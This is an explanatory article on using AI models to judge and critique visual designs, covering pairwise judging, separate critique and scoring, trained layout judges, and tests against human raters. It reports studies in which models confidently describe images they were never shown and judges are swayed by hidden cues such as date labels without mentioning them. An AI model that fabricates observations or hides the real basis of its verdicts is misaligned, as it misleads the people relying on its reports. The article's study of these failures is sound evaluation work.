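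Pairwise comparisons also take far more computing. Ranking 100 designs by comparing every pair takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 requests, against 100 if the judge scores each design once. *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, which Krol and McCormack presented at the International Conference on Computational Creativity in 2026, measured how much this extra computing helped in one artist's practice. The artist has exhibited and sold abstract line drawings made with a program that has 17 adjustable settings, far too many to explore by hand. To build a reference ranking of 100 drawings, the artist made 1,500 comparisons, which were converted into ratings using Glicko, a system related to Elo.

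The one-at-a-time method, CLIP-IQA, writes no critique. It uses CLIP, a model that converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers and places matching ones close together. Software measures how similar a drawing is to the phrase "good design" (*s*₁) and to "bad design" (*s*₂), and the score is:

e^*s*₁ / (e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂)

The paired method used a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The artist prompted it to act as an experienced critic of abstract art, describe each drawing in one sentence, give its reasoning in another, and then name a winner or a draw. Allowing draws stopped the model from reasoning in circles when neither drawing was clearly better.

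| Method | Rank correlation with the artist | Time for 100 drawings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP-IQA, one at a time | 0.79 | Under a second |
| Paired judge, all 4,950 pairs | 0.80 | About 16 minutes |
| Paired judge, a fifth of the pairs | 0.78 | Not reported |
| Paired judge without the descriptions and reasoning | 0.64 | Not reported |
| "Thinking" version of the paired judge | 0.76 | About 45 minutes |

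The two main methods reproduced the artist's ranking equally well, but both were poor at finding the artist's favourites. Krol and McCormack measured the overlap between each method's top list and the artist's as the number of shared drawings divided by the number on either list. For both methods, the overlap was 0.29 for the top 20 (about nine shared drawings) and 0.05 for the top ten (one shared drawing), and the top fives had none in common. The high correlations are probably due in large part to some messy drawings made with random settings, which any sensible method would rank near the bottom.

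The artist nevertheless preferred the paired judge when using the methods to evolve new drawings. Changing the phrases in CLIP-IQA to "insect-like form" and "not insect-like form" had no visible effect, while a paired judge asked for butterflies led the program towards butterfly shapes. The paired judge also led the program towards dark, dense drawings even when prompted to avoid them, and the general art-critic prompt gave better results than most requests for particular forms. Because the study involved only one artist and one drawing program, it provides little evidence about which method would suit other people. But it does show that a good correlation across a mixed set is weak evidence that a judge can choose among the best designs, which is often what people need it to do.

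### Critique and score in one step or two

With the prompt for the pottery studio, the model first writes an open critique, which can mention problems that the rubric missed, and then gives rubric scores. In Huang and colleagues' study of app designs, model judges' ratings were closer to designers' ratings when the models used detailed criteria than when they gave a single overall score.

One model can also write the critique while another gives the score. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* with a method called CreaEval, which scores written answers to a six-step creativity exercise. The exercise starts with finding problems in an imagined future and ends with a plan of action. The first model reads the answer step by step and notes evidence for each criterion. It also carries forward a short summary, because later steps depend on earlier ones. The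 second model scores the answer using only the scenario, the notes and the rubric, without seeing the answer itself.

Two people scored the 200 test answers, with a reliability of 0.84. The researchers measured agreement using a kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, and averaged it over all the criteria and four scoring models from different companies.

| Set-up | Weighted kappa |
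| --- | --- |
| Notes on each step, then a separate scorer | 0.64 |
| The same, without the summary of earlier steps | 0.49 |
| Scores given directly from the answer | 0.24 |
| Notes and scores from the same model | 0.21 |
| Notes on all six steps at once, then a separate scorer | 0.01 |

The first row is a large improvement over direct scoring, but the last row shows that separation alone doesn't produce that improvement. When the first model handled all six steps at once, it wrote only "yes" or "no" for some criteria, so the scorer had almost nothing to base its scores on. The method also beat direct scoring on two simpler writing tasks, so the gain isn't limited to long exercises. It took a median of 173 seconds per answer, compared with 30 for direct scoring, and used about three times as much text.

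Wang and colleagues also found that the four scoring models gave more similar scores under CreaEval, and they interpret this as a sign of stability. But all four models received the same notes, so their scores would be just as similar if the notes were wrong.

Nobody has shown that these gains carry over to pictures. If the first model fails to mention that page A's headline runs over the pot, a scorer that is given only the notes can't take marks off for it. *PosterReward* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the scorer both the poster and the written analysis. Its scorer picked the same poster as people in 83.9% of test pairs without the analysis and 85.7% with it. Further training of the model that writes the analysis raised this to 86.7%. On a second set of higher-quality posters, the total gain was one percentage point. That is much less than CreaEval's improvement,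 perhaps because this scorer had already learned to judge posters.

Lai and colleagues reversed the order for their paired judge, so the model names a winner first and then explains the choice. They wanted a probability for each choice, and a model that has just argued for one poster tends to give it a probability close to 1. Because the explanation comes second, it can't have influenced the choice, and readers shouldn't treat it as the reason.

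### Showing the judge what designers wrote

Using designers' critiques to prompt and train judges largely goes back to *UICrit* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), for which seven hired designers reviewed 983 mobile app screens. Each critique had to describe what good design would look like, how the screen fell short and how to fix it, and the designer drew a box around the relevant part of the screen. The designers then rated each screen's looks, usability and overall quality. The study produced 3,059 critiques, some of which began as comments from Google's Gemini. Given no examples, Gemini had generated 5,927 comments, of which the designers accepted only 13.1%.

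Duan and colleagues then tried putting examples in the prompt. For each new screen, software found screens in the collection that looked similar and served a similar purpose, such as logging in, and gave them to Gemini with the designers' critiques and ratings. Three people gave each of Gemini's comments 1 point if it was accurate and helpful, half a point if partly so, and 0 otherwise. Comments averaged 0.48 with four examples and 0.58 with eight. Gemini's ratings improved more, from 0.22 to 0.53 on a scale where an exact match with the designer's rating earned 1 and a miss by one point earned half. Randomly chosen examples did worse than similar ones.

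The researchers report a 55% improvement over using no examples, and a separate group of designers confirmed it. The comparison between kinds of examples is much less reliable, because it uses six screens and about a dozen comments for each set-up, and two of the three scorers helped write the paper. Each screen's ratings also came from a single designer, so a judge that matches them is matching one person's opinion of that screen.

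Duan and colleagues also found that asking for critiques and boxes in the same request made the critiques worse, so they used two requests. A follow-up, *Visual Prompting with Iterative Refinement for Design Critique Generation* (2024), had the model revise its critiques and boxes repeatedly. In one set of tests, the overlap between its boxes and the designers' boxes rose from 0.120 to 0.357, where 1 would be a perfect match. By then the collection held 11,344 critiques, with three designers for each screen. Models' critiques still seem to be worse than designers'. In *PerceptUI* (2026), designers' comments on screens from this collection scored 0.75 for quality, higher than any tested model's, although that figure comes from just 17 comments.

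Examples may mainly teach a judge how people use the rating scale, such as how often they say "much better", and very little about what they like. In *DesignPref*, Qwen3-VL-235B matched a designer's exact answer, including the strength of the preference, 42.7% of the time after seeing eight of that designer's earlier choices, up from 22.1%. But it picked the screen the designer preferred only slightly more often (56.8%, up from 55.4%). Showing it averaged choices from all 20 designers instead produced nearly the same exact-match rate (41.6%).

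If the scale is the main problem, an evaluator can also correct it afterwards. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score AI-generated pages, then adjusted its scores with curves fitted to designers' ratings of other pages. For example, if designers give an average of 2.8 to pages that the judge scores as 4, a 4 becomes 2.8. The curves never reverse the order of two scores on a criterion, so they make a pass mark more meaningful but can't fix a bad ranking.

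### One judge or a panel

If three model judges each pick the better design in 75% of pairs, their majority will be right 84% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, but only 75% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. Either way, using three judges costs three times as much as using one. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same material, so the majority's accuracy in practice is probably somewhere between 75% and 84%.

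Lai and colleagues used a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GLM-4.5V to label posters for training. Each model judged every pair once in each order, because the models tended to favour the first poster. The researchers needed only pairs with a reliable winner, so they could leave out the doubtful ones. An evaluator ranking four generators can't drop every close comparison without changing the result, but can send the disputed pairs to human raters.

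Panel members should write their own critiques from the design itself, rather than work from shared notes, as the four scorers in CreaEval do. Otherwise, a mistake in the notes can affect every judge's score.

### Training a judge on people's choices

A prompt leaves the model itself unchanged. With enough human judgements, a developer can instead train a model to predict them. The usual method starts from the Bradley-Terry formula. On a leaderboard, that formula gives each generator one fixed strength, but here the model calculates a score *r* from the design itself, so it can also score designs that nobody has voted on. Training makes people's recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of a loss, which for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice. If people preferred design *w* to design *l*:

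loss = ln(1 + e^(−(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*))))

If the two designs have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred design leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. The loss is also about seven times steeper when the preferred design trails by 2 than when it leads by 2, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

This loss treats a slight preference and a strong one alike. *DesignPref* used a different loss that takes strength into account:

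loss = max(0, *m* − (*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)))

Here *m* is the lead that the preferred design should have, and it is larger when the designer answered "much better". Once the lead reaches *m*, the pair has no further effect on training. The models trained for individual designers picked the right screen 60.2% of the time with this loss and 57.2% of the time with a loss that ignored the strength of the preference.

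To write critiques, a model needs another kind of training, in which it learns to predict a written critique word by word. *Can Vision Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (2026) trains models on both the correct answer and the reasoning that leads to it. According to *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026), developers have also trained judges and generators on designers' sketches and screen revisions.

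Developers often create examples when they have too few from humans. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted violations of 19 interface principles in web pages, had a stronger model confirm that each was visible, and rewarded a small model for finding them. The small model's F1 score, which is high only when a model finds most violations and raises few false alarms, rose from 36% to 84%. Planted flaws are likely to be more clear-cut than those generators produce on their own, so the model could score lower on real pages.

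Lai and colleagues took their 70,000 training preferences from the panel of models and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the example analyses. People labelled only the test pairs, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least three of four annotators agreed. The judge's accuracy of about 86% therefore applies to pairs with a fairly clear winner. On the higher-quality posters, HPSv3, a judge trained on general images, was only 41.2% accurate, worse than guessing, so a scorer that works on photographs and paintings may be useless for posters.

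### DesignSense: a trained judge of layouts

In *DesignSense*, Gopal, Jain and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that judged only layout. They took existing design templates and had a layout model rearrange the same text and pictures, often on a canvas with different proportions. Other models removed layouts with obvious faults and tidied the rest. This produced 10,235 pairs of designs with the same elements, so any preference had to be based on the arrangement. Crowd workers labelled about 80% of the pairs and the authors the rest, choosing "left", "right", "both good" or "both bad".

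The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 8,735 of the pairs. They also gave it templates in which they had shifted or resized 70% of the elements, labelled as bad, and this helped a little. They tested it on 1,000 new pairs against the leading models of 2025:

| Judge | Right side, when both judge and person chose one | Same answer out of four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DesignSense | 73.2% | 51.9% |
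| OpenAI o3 with examples | 71.9% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.3% | 37.7% |
| Another person, in a trial of about 100 pairs | 81% | 56% |

InternVL3-8B, the model that the researchers started from, scored only 55.3% in the first column and 29.1% in the second, so training improved it a lot on both measures. The trained model was only slightly better than o3 and GPT-5 at choosing between left and right. Its main advantage was in predicting when people would call both layouts good or both bad, which is useful to a developer who wants to discard weak designs before anyone sees them. The scores in the first column are not strictly comparable, because each model could avoid difficult pairs by answering "both" and was therefore scored on different pairs.

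The advantage also depended on the source of the layouts. On 500 pairs from another collection, DesignSense matched human judgments about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro did (46.4% and 45.4% of the time). On layouts from a different generator, it matched them 68.3% of the time, compared with 42.5% for Gemini. A studio with its own kind of layout would have to test the judge on a sample before relying on it.

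Gopal and colleagues used the judge to improve a layout generator in two ways. When they retrained the generator using DesignSense to provide the rewards, its win rate rose from 14.3% to 18.0% according to GPT-4o, and from 15.5% to 18.4% according to GPT-5. They also had the original generator make ten layouts for each design and used DesignSense to pick the best. GPT-5 preferred the chosen layout to the template's original layout 20.2% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a single attempt.

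No people judged these improvements. GPT-5 had disagreed with human choices in almost 30% of the test pairs where both picked a side, so a client might not notice a gain of three or four points in its verdicts. The researchers could check by showing people the single attempt and the layout that DesignSense picked side by side, unlabeled, and counting the votes.

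## Whether the critique describes the design and explains the score

A model judge might write this critique of the pottery studio's page A: "The page has a clear visual hierarchy and a warm palette that suits the craft. The layout leads the eye to the booking button, though tighter spacing would strengthen the call to action." The critique is well written, but it could also describe page B, and a model could have written it from the brief alone.

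Anyone who plans to use such critiques needs to know whether they are about the design being scored, whether a person would write anything similar, and whether writing them makes the score more accurate. The fullest evidence on the first two points comes from photography, because photographers have critiqued each other's pictures online for years.

### Critiques of photographs the model couldn't see

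For *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,227 posts from r/photocritique, a Reddit forum where photographers post a picture with a title and short description and ask for advice. (An MLLM is a language model that also reads images.) The researchers kept the three highest-rated critiques of each photograph. Nine models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.5, then wrote three critiques of each photograph. In the main version of the task, the researchers prompted each model to act as an experienced photographer and write 50 to 150 words.

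Software turned each critique into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as a perfect match. Each model critique's score was its similarity to the closest of the three human critiques. For 500 of the posts, the researchers also ran two controls, giving the models the correct title and description with either somebody else's photograph or no photograph.

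| Model | Right photograph | Wrong photograph | No photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.598 | 0.513 | 0.603 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.643 | 0.531 | 0.598 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.649 | 0.544 | 0.579 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.651 | 0.541 | 0.579 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.634 | 0.527 | 0.541 |

Adding the correct photograph to the text raised similarity by only about 0.03 on average across all the models and the three prompts tested this way. Ghiasvand and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect the text of the post and a stable critiquing style.

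That is a fair reading of the scores, but it doesn't mean the models ignored the pictures. For every model, a wrong photograph gave lower similarity than no photograph, presumably because the model described what it saw there. The text also reveals much of what a critique will discuss. If a photographer asks "is it too dark?", everyone who answers will discuss darkness, whether or not they can see the picture.

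The test also does not compare a model's critique with the one it wrote without the photograph. With the photograph, the model could replace a vague remark about light with a correct one about a cropped wing, but the score would barely change if none of the three people had mentioned the wing.

Kimi-K2.6 gained the most from the photograph, about 0.09, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 0.07. Kimi's gain may be inflated, because without an image it declined to write a critique for 11% of posts, while the other models almost never declined. If its average without the image includes those refusals and they scored about 0.2, the critiques it did write would average about 0.58, and its gain would be nearer 0.05.

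### Why text similarity misleads

Suppose a designer writes of page A, "The headline runs over the pot's rim, so move it up." One model's critique reads, "The headline runs over the pot's rim, so leave it there," which shares most of the designer's words but gives the opposite advice. Another model's critique reads, "The title collides with the drawing and needs more room," which gives much the same advice as the designer in different words.

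Length also affects these scores. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If that sequence has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the usual score is 2*L* / (*m* + *n*). A 120-word critique that shares 12 words in order with a 54-word human one scores 24/174, or 0.14. Shortening the critique to 50 words might reduce the shared sequence to nine words but raise the score to 18/104, or 0.17.

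In the photography study, Gemma-4-31B's ROUGE-L score rose from 0.147 to 0.163 when the prompt asked for 30 to 60 words instead of 50 to 150. Human critiques score 0.147 against each other, so changing the word limit alone moved the model from matching the human score to exceeding it. The choice of measure matters even more. In the main version of the task, all nine models scored above the human figure on two of the study's four measures, and none did on the other two.

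*NTIRE 2026 The 3rd Restore Any Image Model (RAIM) Challenge* (2026), a contest in judging image quality, still scores models' written reasons by their word overlap with experts' text. It also uses a model judge, because word matching often misses the meaning.

### What people leave out

People's critiques averaged 54 words and the models' between 101 and 151. The models' critiques also covered far more topics. Each of the nine models mentioned composition in at least 97% of its critiques, while people did so in 48% of theirs. Mood came up in 61% to 83% of the models' critiques and about 11% of people's. Asking the models for 30 to 60 words narrowed the gap, but the models tested this way still mentioned composition in more than 90% of their critiques.

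These percentages come from a search for keywords such as "framing" and "leading line", which misses comments about composition made in plain language. For example, the search didn't count one person's advice to pan left so that a butterfly would face into the picture. When GPT-4o labelled a sample of critiques instead, it found that 69% of the human critiques discussed composition, compared with 84% to 97% for the models. The models still discussed composition more often, but the gap was considerably smaller than the 97% against 48% from the keyword search.

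A person who mentions only one thing also tells the photographer what matters most, which a model doesn't do when it works through composition, light, colour and mood, even if every remark is correct. For a developer with an hour to improve page A, "the headline runs over the pot" is more useful alone than listed among six other remarks. The prompt for the pottery studio therefore limits the critique to the single worst problem.

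Three critiques of one photograph by the same model were also nearly identical in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.97, while three people's critiques averaged 0.44. This comparison is a bit unfair, since one person asked to critique a photograph three times would probably repeat themselves too. Still, running the same model three times is a poor substitute for asking three designers. Asking for three different critiques in one request lowered the models' average similarity to between 0.60 and 0.79.

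Some differences concern quality as well as style. One photographer posted a night street scene and asked whether they should have focused on something else, since everything but the street was blurry. The people who replied explained the blur and criticised the composition. Two small models praised the blur for adding depth. Kimi-K2.6 wrote that the blur looked accidental and the neon sign should have been sharp. In the examples Ghiasvand and colleagues print, the stronger models usually answer the photographer's question and name the fault, though still at greater length than people do.

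A model's critique can differ from a person's without being worse. The forum's critics are volunteers of mixed ability, and a photographer might prefer a model's thorough critique to a stranger's casual one.

### Which critique is more useful?

Ghiasvand and colleagues asked four model judges whether critiques describe the design and explain the score. For each of six of the critique-writing models, every judge saw 100 photographs, each with one human critique and one critique from that model in random order. The judges disagreed sharply about the two small models. GPT-4o preferred InternVL3-8B's critique to the human one in 81% of pairs, while Claude Opus 5 preferred it in 9% of the same pairs.

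The judges mostly agreed on how far two critiques overlapped, but not on which one would help a photographer more. When they rated how similar the two critiques were in substance, from 1 to 5, any two judges were within a point of each other on 98% of pairs. They put every model between 2 ("mostly different") and 3 ("half similar"). Two people who rated 150 of the pairs gave an average of 2.59, which is in the same range.

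All four judges preferred GPT-5.5's critiques to the human ones, in 85% to 99% of pairs. The margin shrank when the models wrote 30 to 60 words, so some of the preference was for length. More importantly, nobody asked people which critique was more useful. The result justifies running that test with photographers, but it doesn't show that they would prefer the model's advice.

### Does reasoning first make the score better?

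Orwig and Beaty's second study tested this directly for creativity ratings, using the same AI-generated images and hand-drawn sketches as their first. DALL-E 3 had made the 992 images from short sets of words written by participants, and three trained people had rated each one. Participants had drawn the 1,500 sketches, each from one of three incomplete shapes, and a large group of trained raters had scored them.

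The models Kimi K2.5, GLM-5v Turbo and Qwen 3.6 Plus each rated every picture twice with the same prompt, once with built-in reasoning off and once with it on. The table shows how closely each set of ratings correlated with people's ratings.

| Model and pictures | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5, AI images | 0.636 | 0.648 | +0.012 |
| GLM-5v Turbo, AI images | 0.572 | 0.570 | −0.002 |
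| Qwen 3.6 Plus, AI images | 0.637 | 0.562 | −0.075 |
| Kimi K2.5, sketches | 0.550 | 0.544 | −0.005 |
| GLM-5v Turbo, sketches | 0.462 | 0.444 | −0.018 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, sketches | 0.535 | 0.470 | −0.065 |

Reasoning made almost no difference to how closely two of the models matched people's ratings, and it made the third slightly worse. But many individual ratings changed, since a model's ratings with and without reasoning correlated at only 0.51 to 0.76. Some of that change may be ordinary variation between runs, which Orwig and Beaty could have measured by running the same setting twice.

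Other studies have found gains from written reasoning. In *One Model, Two Minds*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) told four open models to reason step by step before scoring photographs. The models' scores for aesthetic appeal got closer to people's, but their scores for technical faults such as blur and noise became less accurate. Written reasoning also helped Krol and McCormack's judge of line drawings a lot, and Lai and colleagues' judge of posters a little.

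The effect seems to depend on the model, the task and the kind of writing. Orwig and Beaty tested the private reasoning a model produces before it answers, which can run to dozens of sentences, rather than a short critique written for a designer. An evaluator who has human ratings for a hundred designs can score the designs with and without a critique in an afternoon. The results would be better evidence for their own kind of design than any of these studies.

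### Does the critique explain the score?

Orwig and Beaty also tested whether the reasoning was connected to the rating. They removed every digit from the reasoning, then gave GPT-5.4 Nano, another model, the text without the picture and asked it to guess the rating. Its guesses correlated with the real ratings at 0.82 and matched them exactly 69.8% of the time.

The overall correlation is inflated because it combines the two sets, and the models generally gave polished images higher marks than sketches. Taken separately, the correlation was 0.81 for the AI images and 0.65 for the sketches. In the AI image set, 23% of the sentences in the reasoning also discussed the rating scale or settled on a rating instead of giving evidence. Removing the digits would leave phrases such as "moderately creative", which the prompt for sketches gave as the name for a 3. Leaving out those sentences entirely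 would have made the test harder.

Even so, someone who read only the reasoning could usually guess the rating to within a point. This consistency is useful because a critique full of praise beside a score of 1 would confuse readers.

Being able to guess a rating from the reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning produced the rating. Orwig and Beaty argue that if the reasoning were only a justification invented afterwards, the guesses should be unrelated to the ratings. But if a model first chose a 4 and then wrote three sentences of praise to support it, a reader could guess the 4 from the praise just as easily.

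Another of their results suggests that the description and the score are partly independent. The models correctly identified what a sketch showed about 65% of the time. Their ratings correlated with people's at 0.49 when the identification was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A model can mistake a boat for a fish and still give the drawing roughly the rating that people would, so an accurate score is weak evidence that the accompanying critique is accurate.

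Finding out what causes a verdict requires changing something and seeing whether the verdict changes. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one text in each pair as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On creative writing, the swap changed how often the six judge models picked the first text by between 9 and 71 percentage points. Four of the models never mentioned the dates in their reasons, and the other two did so in at most 5% of cases. Sensible reasons therefore can't rule out an influence that the judge doesn't mention. The models tested were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, and newer ones may be less easily swayed.

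Few researchers have run tests like this. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that earlier studies checked whether judges' explanations were coherent or consistent, but not whether they reflected how the judge had decided. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found that misleading labels affected judges of text summaries much less when the judges first had to write notes citing the source, then score from those notes without editing them. In a setup like that, the notes help to produce the score, but they can still be wrong about the design.

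The simplest test for page A is to fix the fault. If the critique gives the overlapping headline as the reason the page lost a point for composition, a developer can move the headline up a line, change nothing else and have the judge score the page again. If the score doesn't change, either the headline wasn't the reason or the scale is too coarse to reflect the repair. Having the judge compare both versions side by side would help to distinguish these two explanations.

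### Is a critique worth having anyway?

Orwig and Beaty argue that a model's reasoning is useful for seeing how it judges, even if it doesn't improve the rating. They found that models tended to rate a picture higher than people did when more of their reasoning was about polish and technique, and lower when more of it was about originality. If a model's reasoning dwells on polish in a test of creativity, an evaluator has good reason to check its scores against people's. Reasoning that raises no such concern doesn't show that the scores are reliable, since the model may leave out what influenced them.

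A critique can be useful even if it has no connection to the score. If a developer reads in a model's critique that page A's booking button is too pale, they can check the button and fix it in ten minutes, whether or not the paleness lowered the score. A critique used for revision needs to be accurate and to identify something important. It needs to give the real reason for the score only when someone uses it as an explanation, for example when an agency tells a client why their page came second.

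Accurate remarks don't always lead to good revisions, however. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested explanations of why a request had been denied, using cases where the researchers could check whether following the explanation would get the request approved. Three model judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. But using those ratings to choose between an explanation that worked and one that didn't would give the right answer only about 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When judges were asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the figure was 97% for GPT-6 Luna and 67% for Qwen3.8-27B. Asking a judge about the outcome is better, but the researchers could tell which judge to trust only because they knew the real outcomes.

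With designs, people have to judge whether a revision is better. The studio could give the generator page A with its critique and ask for a revision, then have people choose between the old and new pages without knowing which is which. It should also make a second revision of page A using a critique of some other page. If that revision beats the old page just as often, the improvement came from having another attempt rather than from the critique. I know of no published test like this for designs.

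### Checking with the wrong image

Removing or swapping the image is the easiest way to test whether a judge's critiques depend on the design, and it needs no human ratings. It also catches cases where the screenshot never reaches the model, which could otherwise go unnoticed because the model may still write fluent critiques. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading late-2025 models questions about pictures without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, and for most of them this rose to between 90% and 100% with the kind of extra instructions that evaluators often add.

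Judge models differ widely in how much their scores depend on the image. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models score answers to questions about images on a scale of 1 to 10, then score them again with each image replaced by a black rectangle. They measured the drop in score as a fraction of the largest possible drop, so a fall from 9 to 5 is 4 of a possible 8 points, or 0.5. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.91, Claude Opus 4.5 0.68 and GPT-5.1 only 0.19, which means GPT-5.1 gave many answers nearly the same score as before when it couldn't see the image. All three models are from 2025, so an evaluator should test the current judge rather than rely on these figures.

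For the pottery studio, the check could go like this:

1. Collect 40 designs, in ten groups of four made for the same brief. Have the judge critique and score each one twice, to see how much its output varies with nothing changed.
2. Run the same prompt with the image swapped for another design from the group, and again with no image. Remove any source code too, since the model could describe the page from that. Don't mention the change. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 answered differently when the prompt admitted that the image was missing.
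3. Give a person the judge's first critique of each design, along with the four designs from its group, and ask which design it describes. Guessing would get about ten of the 40 right.
4. Compare the scores. With page B's image in place of page A's, the judge should give roughly page B's score. With no image, it should decline to score.

The designs in a group need to share a brief because a model can guess much of a design from the brief alone. For a pottery page, it could guess warm colours and a booking button, but it probably wouldn't mention term dates running along the curve of a pot unless it had seen the image of page A.

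If the person in the third step gets 35 right, the critiques are mostly specific to their designs. They could still contain mistakes, so the person should also mark each remark as true or false of the page. Using a second model for this is risky. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that 14 judges were more likely to accept an answer that contradicted the image when it came with a coherent explanation. If a model must do the checking, it should get one claim at a time, such as "the headline overlaps the pot", without the argument around it.

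## Testing a model judge against human judgements

### How well one person predicts the others

A fair test of a model judge compares its agreement with people to how well one person predicts the others, on the same designs and with the same scoring method. Agreeing with people on 70% of pairs would be mediocre if people agreed with one another on 95%. But two designers in *DesignPref* chose the same screen only 62% of the time, so no judge could agree with all the designers in that study.

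Comparing a model judge's agreement with a panel's majority to the agreement between two people overrates the judge, because a majority is easier to predict than any one member. Suppose 20 people vote on many pairs of pages, and each independently gives the more popular answer 75% of the time. Two of them then agree on 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of pairs. If a model judge matches the panel's majority on 70% of pairs, it exceeds that figure, but it is still slightly worse than a typical panel member, who matches the majority of the other 19 on about 75%.

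To avoid this mistake, the evaluator holds out each person in turn, compares their choices with the majority of the rest, and compares the judge's choices with the same majority. Ratings need the same treatment. If a single rater's scores have a reliability *r* of 0.25, that person's correlation with the average of *n* others is:

*r* / √[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

With eleven others, this comes to 0.44, so a judge whose scores correlate at 0.50 with the panel's average would predict that average better than a typical panel member would.

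### A test on 654 pairs of web pages

In October 2025, Li and colleagues published a test that compares model judges with human judgements of web pages. They began with 10,501 requests from a public arena, each with two generated pages and a user's vote. They discarded requests that were unclear, unsafe or duplicated, along with pages that wouldn't run, which left 1,713 pairs. Experts labelled a sample of these, and 654 pairs made it into the final benchmark. One page won in 545 of them, and the other 109 were ties.

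Before labelling the sample, the researchers had two experts judge 100 pairs without a rubric. They then wrote rubrics for 50 pairs and had two annotators judge those pairs. Each rubric had yes-or-no checks under three headings: whether the page did what the user wanted, how it looked and was built, and how it behaved in use.

| Who is compared | Agreement with ties counted | Agreement with ties left out |
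| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts and the original voters | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Two experts without a rubric | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Two annotators with a rubric | 92.0% | 95.5% |

The rubric raised agreement between the experts from 65% to 92%, mostly by making them more consistent about when to call a tie. When both picked a winner, they already agreed 91% of the time without the rubric. That is far above the 62% in *DesignPref*, probably because when two web pages both work, one often does visibly more of what the user asked for.

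Experts agreed with the original voters in only 53% of cases, so a model judge that scored 53% against those voters would have done as well as an expert. The same score against the experts' final labels would be poor. Those labels also depend on what the rubric covers, so they are a sound test of whether a judge can tell which page better fulfils a request, but a much weaker test of its taste.

The researchers tested 17 models on single pages and on pairs of pages. They also tested an agent that operated each page in a browser and worked through the rubric.

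| Judge | Pages scored one at a time | Pages compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 65.8% |
| Agent with a browser | 60.6% | Not tested |
| People | Not tested | 84.6% |

With 654 pairs, the 95% interval around 70.3% is about ±3.5 points. The 14-point gap between the best judge and people is clearly real, but the order of the leading judges is uncertain. On digital design requests, which made up a third of the total, the best judge reached 72.5% and people reached 84.2%.

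Ties may account for a good part of the gap between GPT-4.1 and people. Only 545 of the 654 pairs had a winner, so a judge that never called a tie could score at most 83.3%. GPT-4.1 matched the label on 460 pairs. If none of those was a tie, it picked the right winner in 84% of the pairs that had one; if some were, the figure is lower. People matched the label on 553 pairs, so they must have recognised at least eight ties. A developer who only wants to know which page is better would need the scores with ties left out, which could be quite different.

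Model judges did better when they compared two pages than when they scored each one separately, by more than eight points on average. The agent, which scored pages separately, did about as well as GPT-4.1 with the same method and worse than the best model, at 63.9%. The agent could click through each page, but it made mistakes in planning and carrying out the checks.

When the judges compared pages, simply asking which was better worked about as well as giving them detailed criteria. When they scored pages separately, though, yes-or-no checks worked much better than five-point scales. This fits the gain Huang and colleagues got from detailed criteria, because their judges also scored designs separately.

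Judges that saw only the screenshots matched the labels in about 60% of comparisons. GPT-4.1's agreement with the labels fell from 70.3% to 60.6% without the code, but only to 69.6% without the screenshots. These results are weak evidence about how well the models judge appearance, because the labels depended partly on things that a screenshot can't show.

All these judges date from 2025, and several generations of models have followed. Huang and colleagues' judges, tested in 2026, reached 76.6% with detailed criteria, but on app designs and with different voters, so the rise from 70.3% doesn't measure progress. Running a current judge on the same 654 pairs, which are public, would show whether it has closed the gap.

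### Agreement about designs and agreement about generators

A model judge can rank generators correctly much more easily than it can judge single designs, because averaging over many briefs cancels out most of its errors. That ranking is enough for someone choosing which generator to subscribe to, but a developer choosing between two versions of a page needs a judge that is right about single designs.

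Suppose a judge and a group of voters each score every design, and that a quarter of the variance in both sets of scores comes from the generator. Some generators are simply better, and the judge and the voters agree exactly on which. The other three-quarters of the variance concerns the individual design, and there the judge and the voters have nothing in common. The correlation between their scores for single designs is then the shared part of the variance:

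*r* = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25

Now average each generator's scores over 33 briefs. The shared quarter stays the same, while the unshared part shrinks to a thirty-third of its size:

*r* = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75/33) = 0.92

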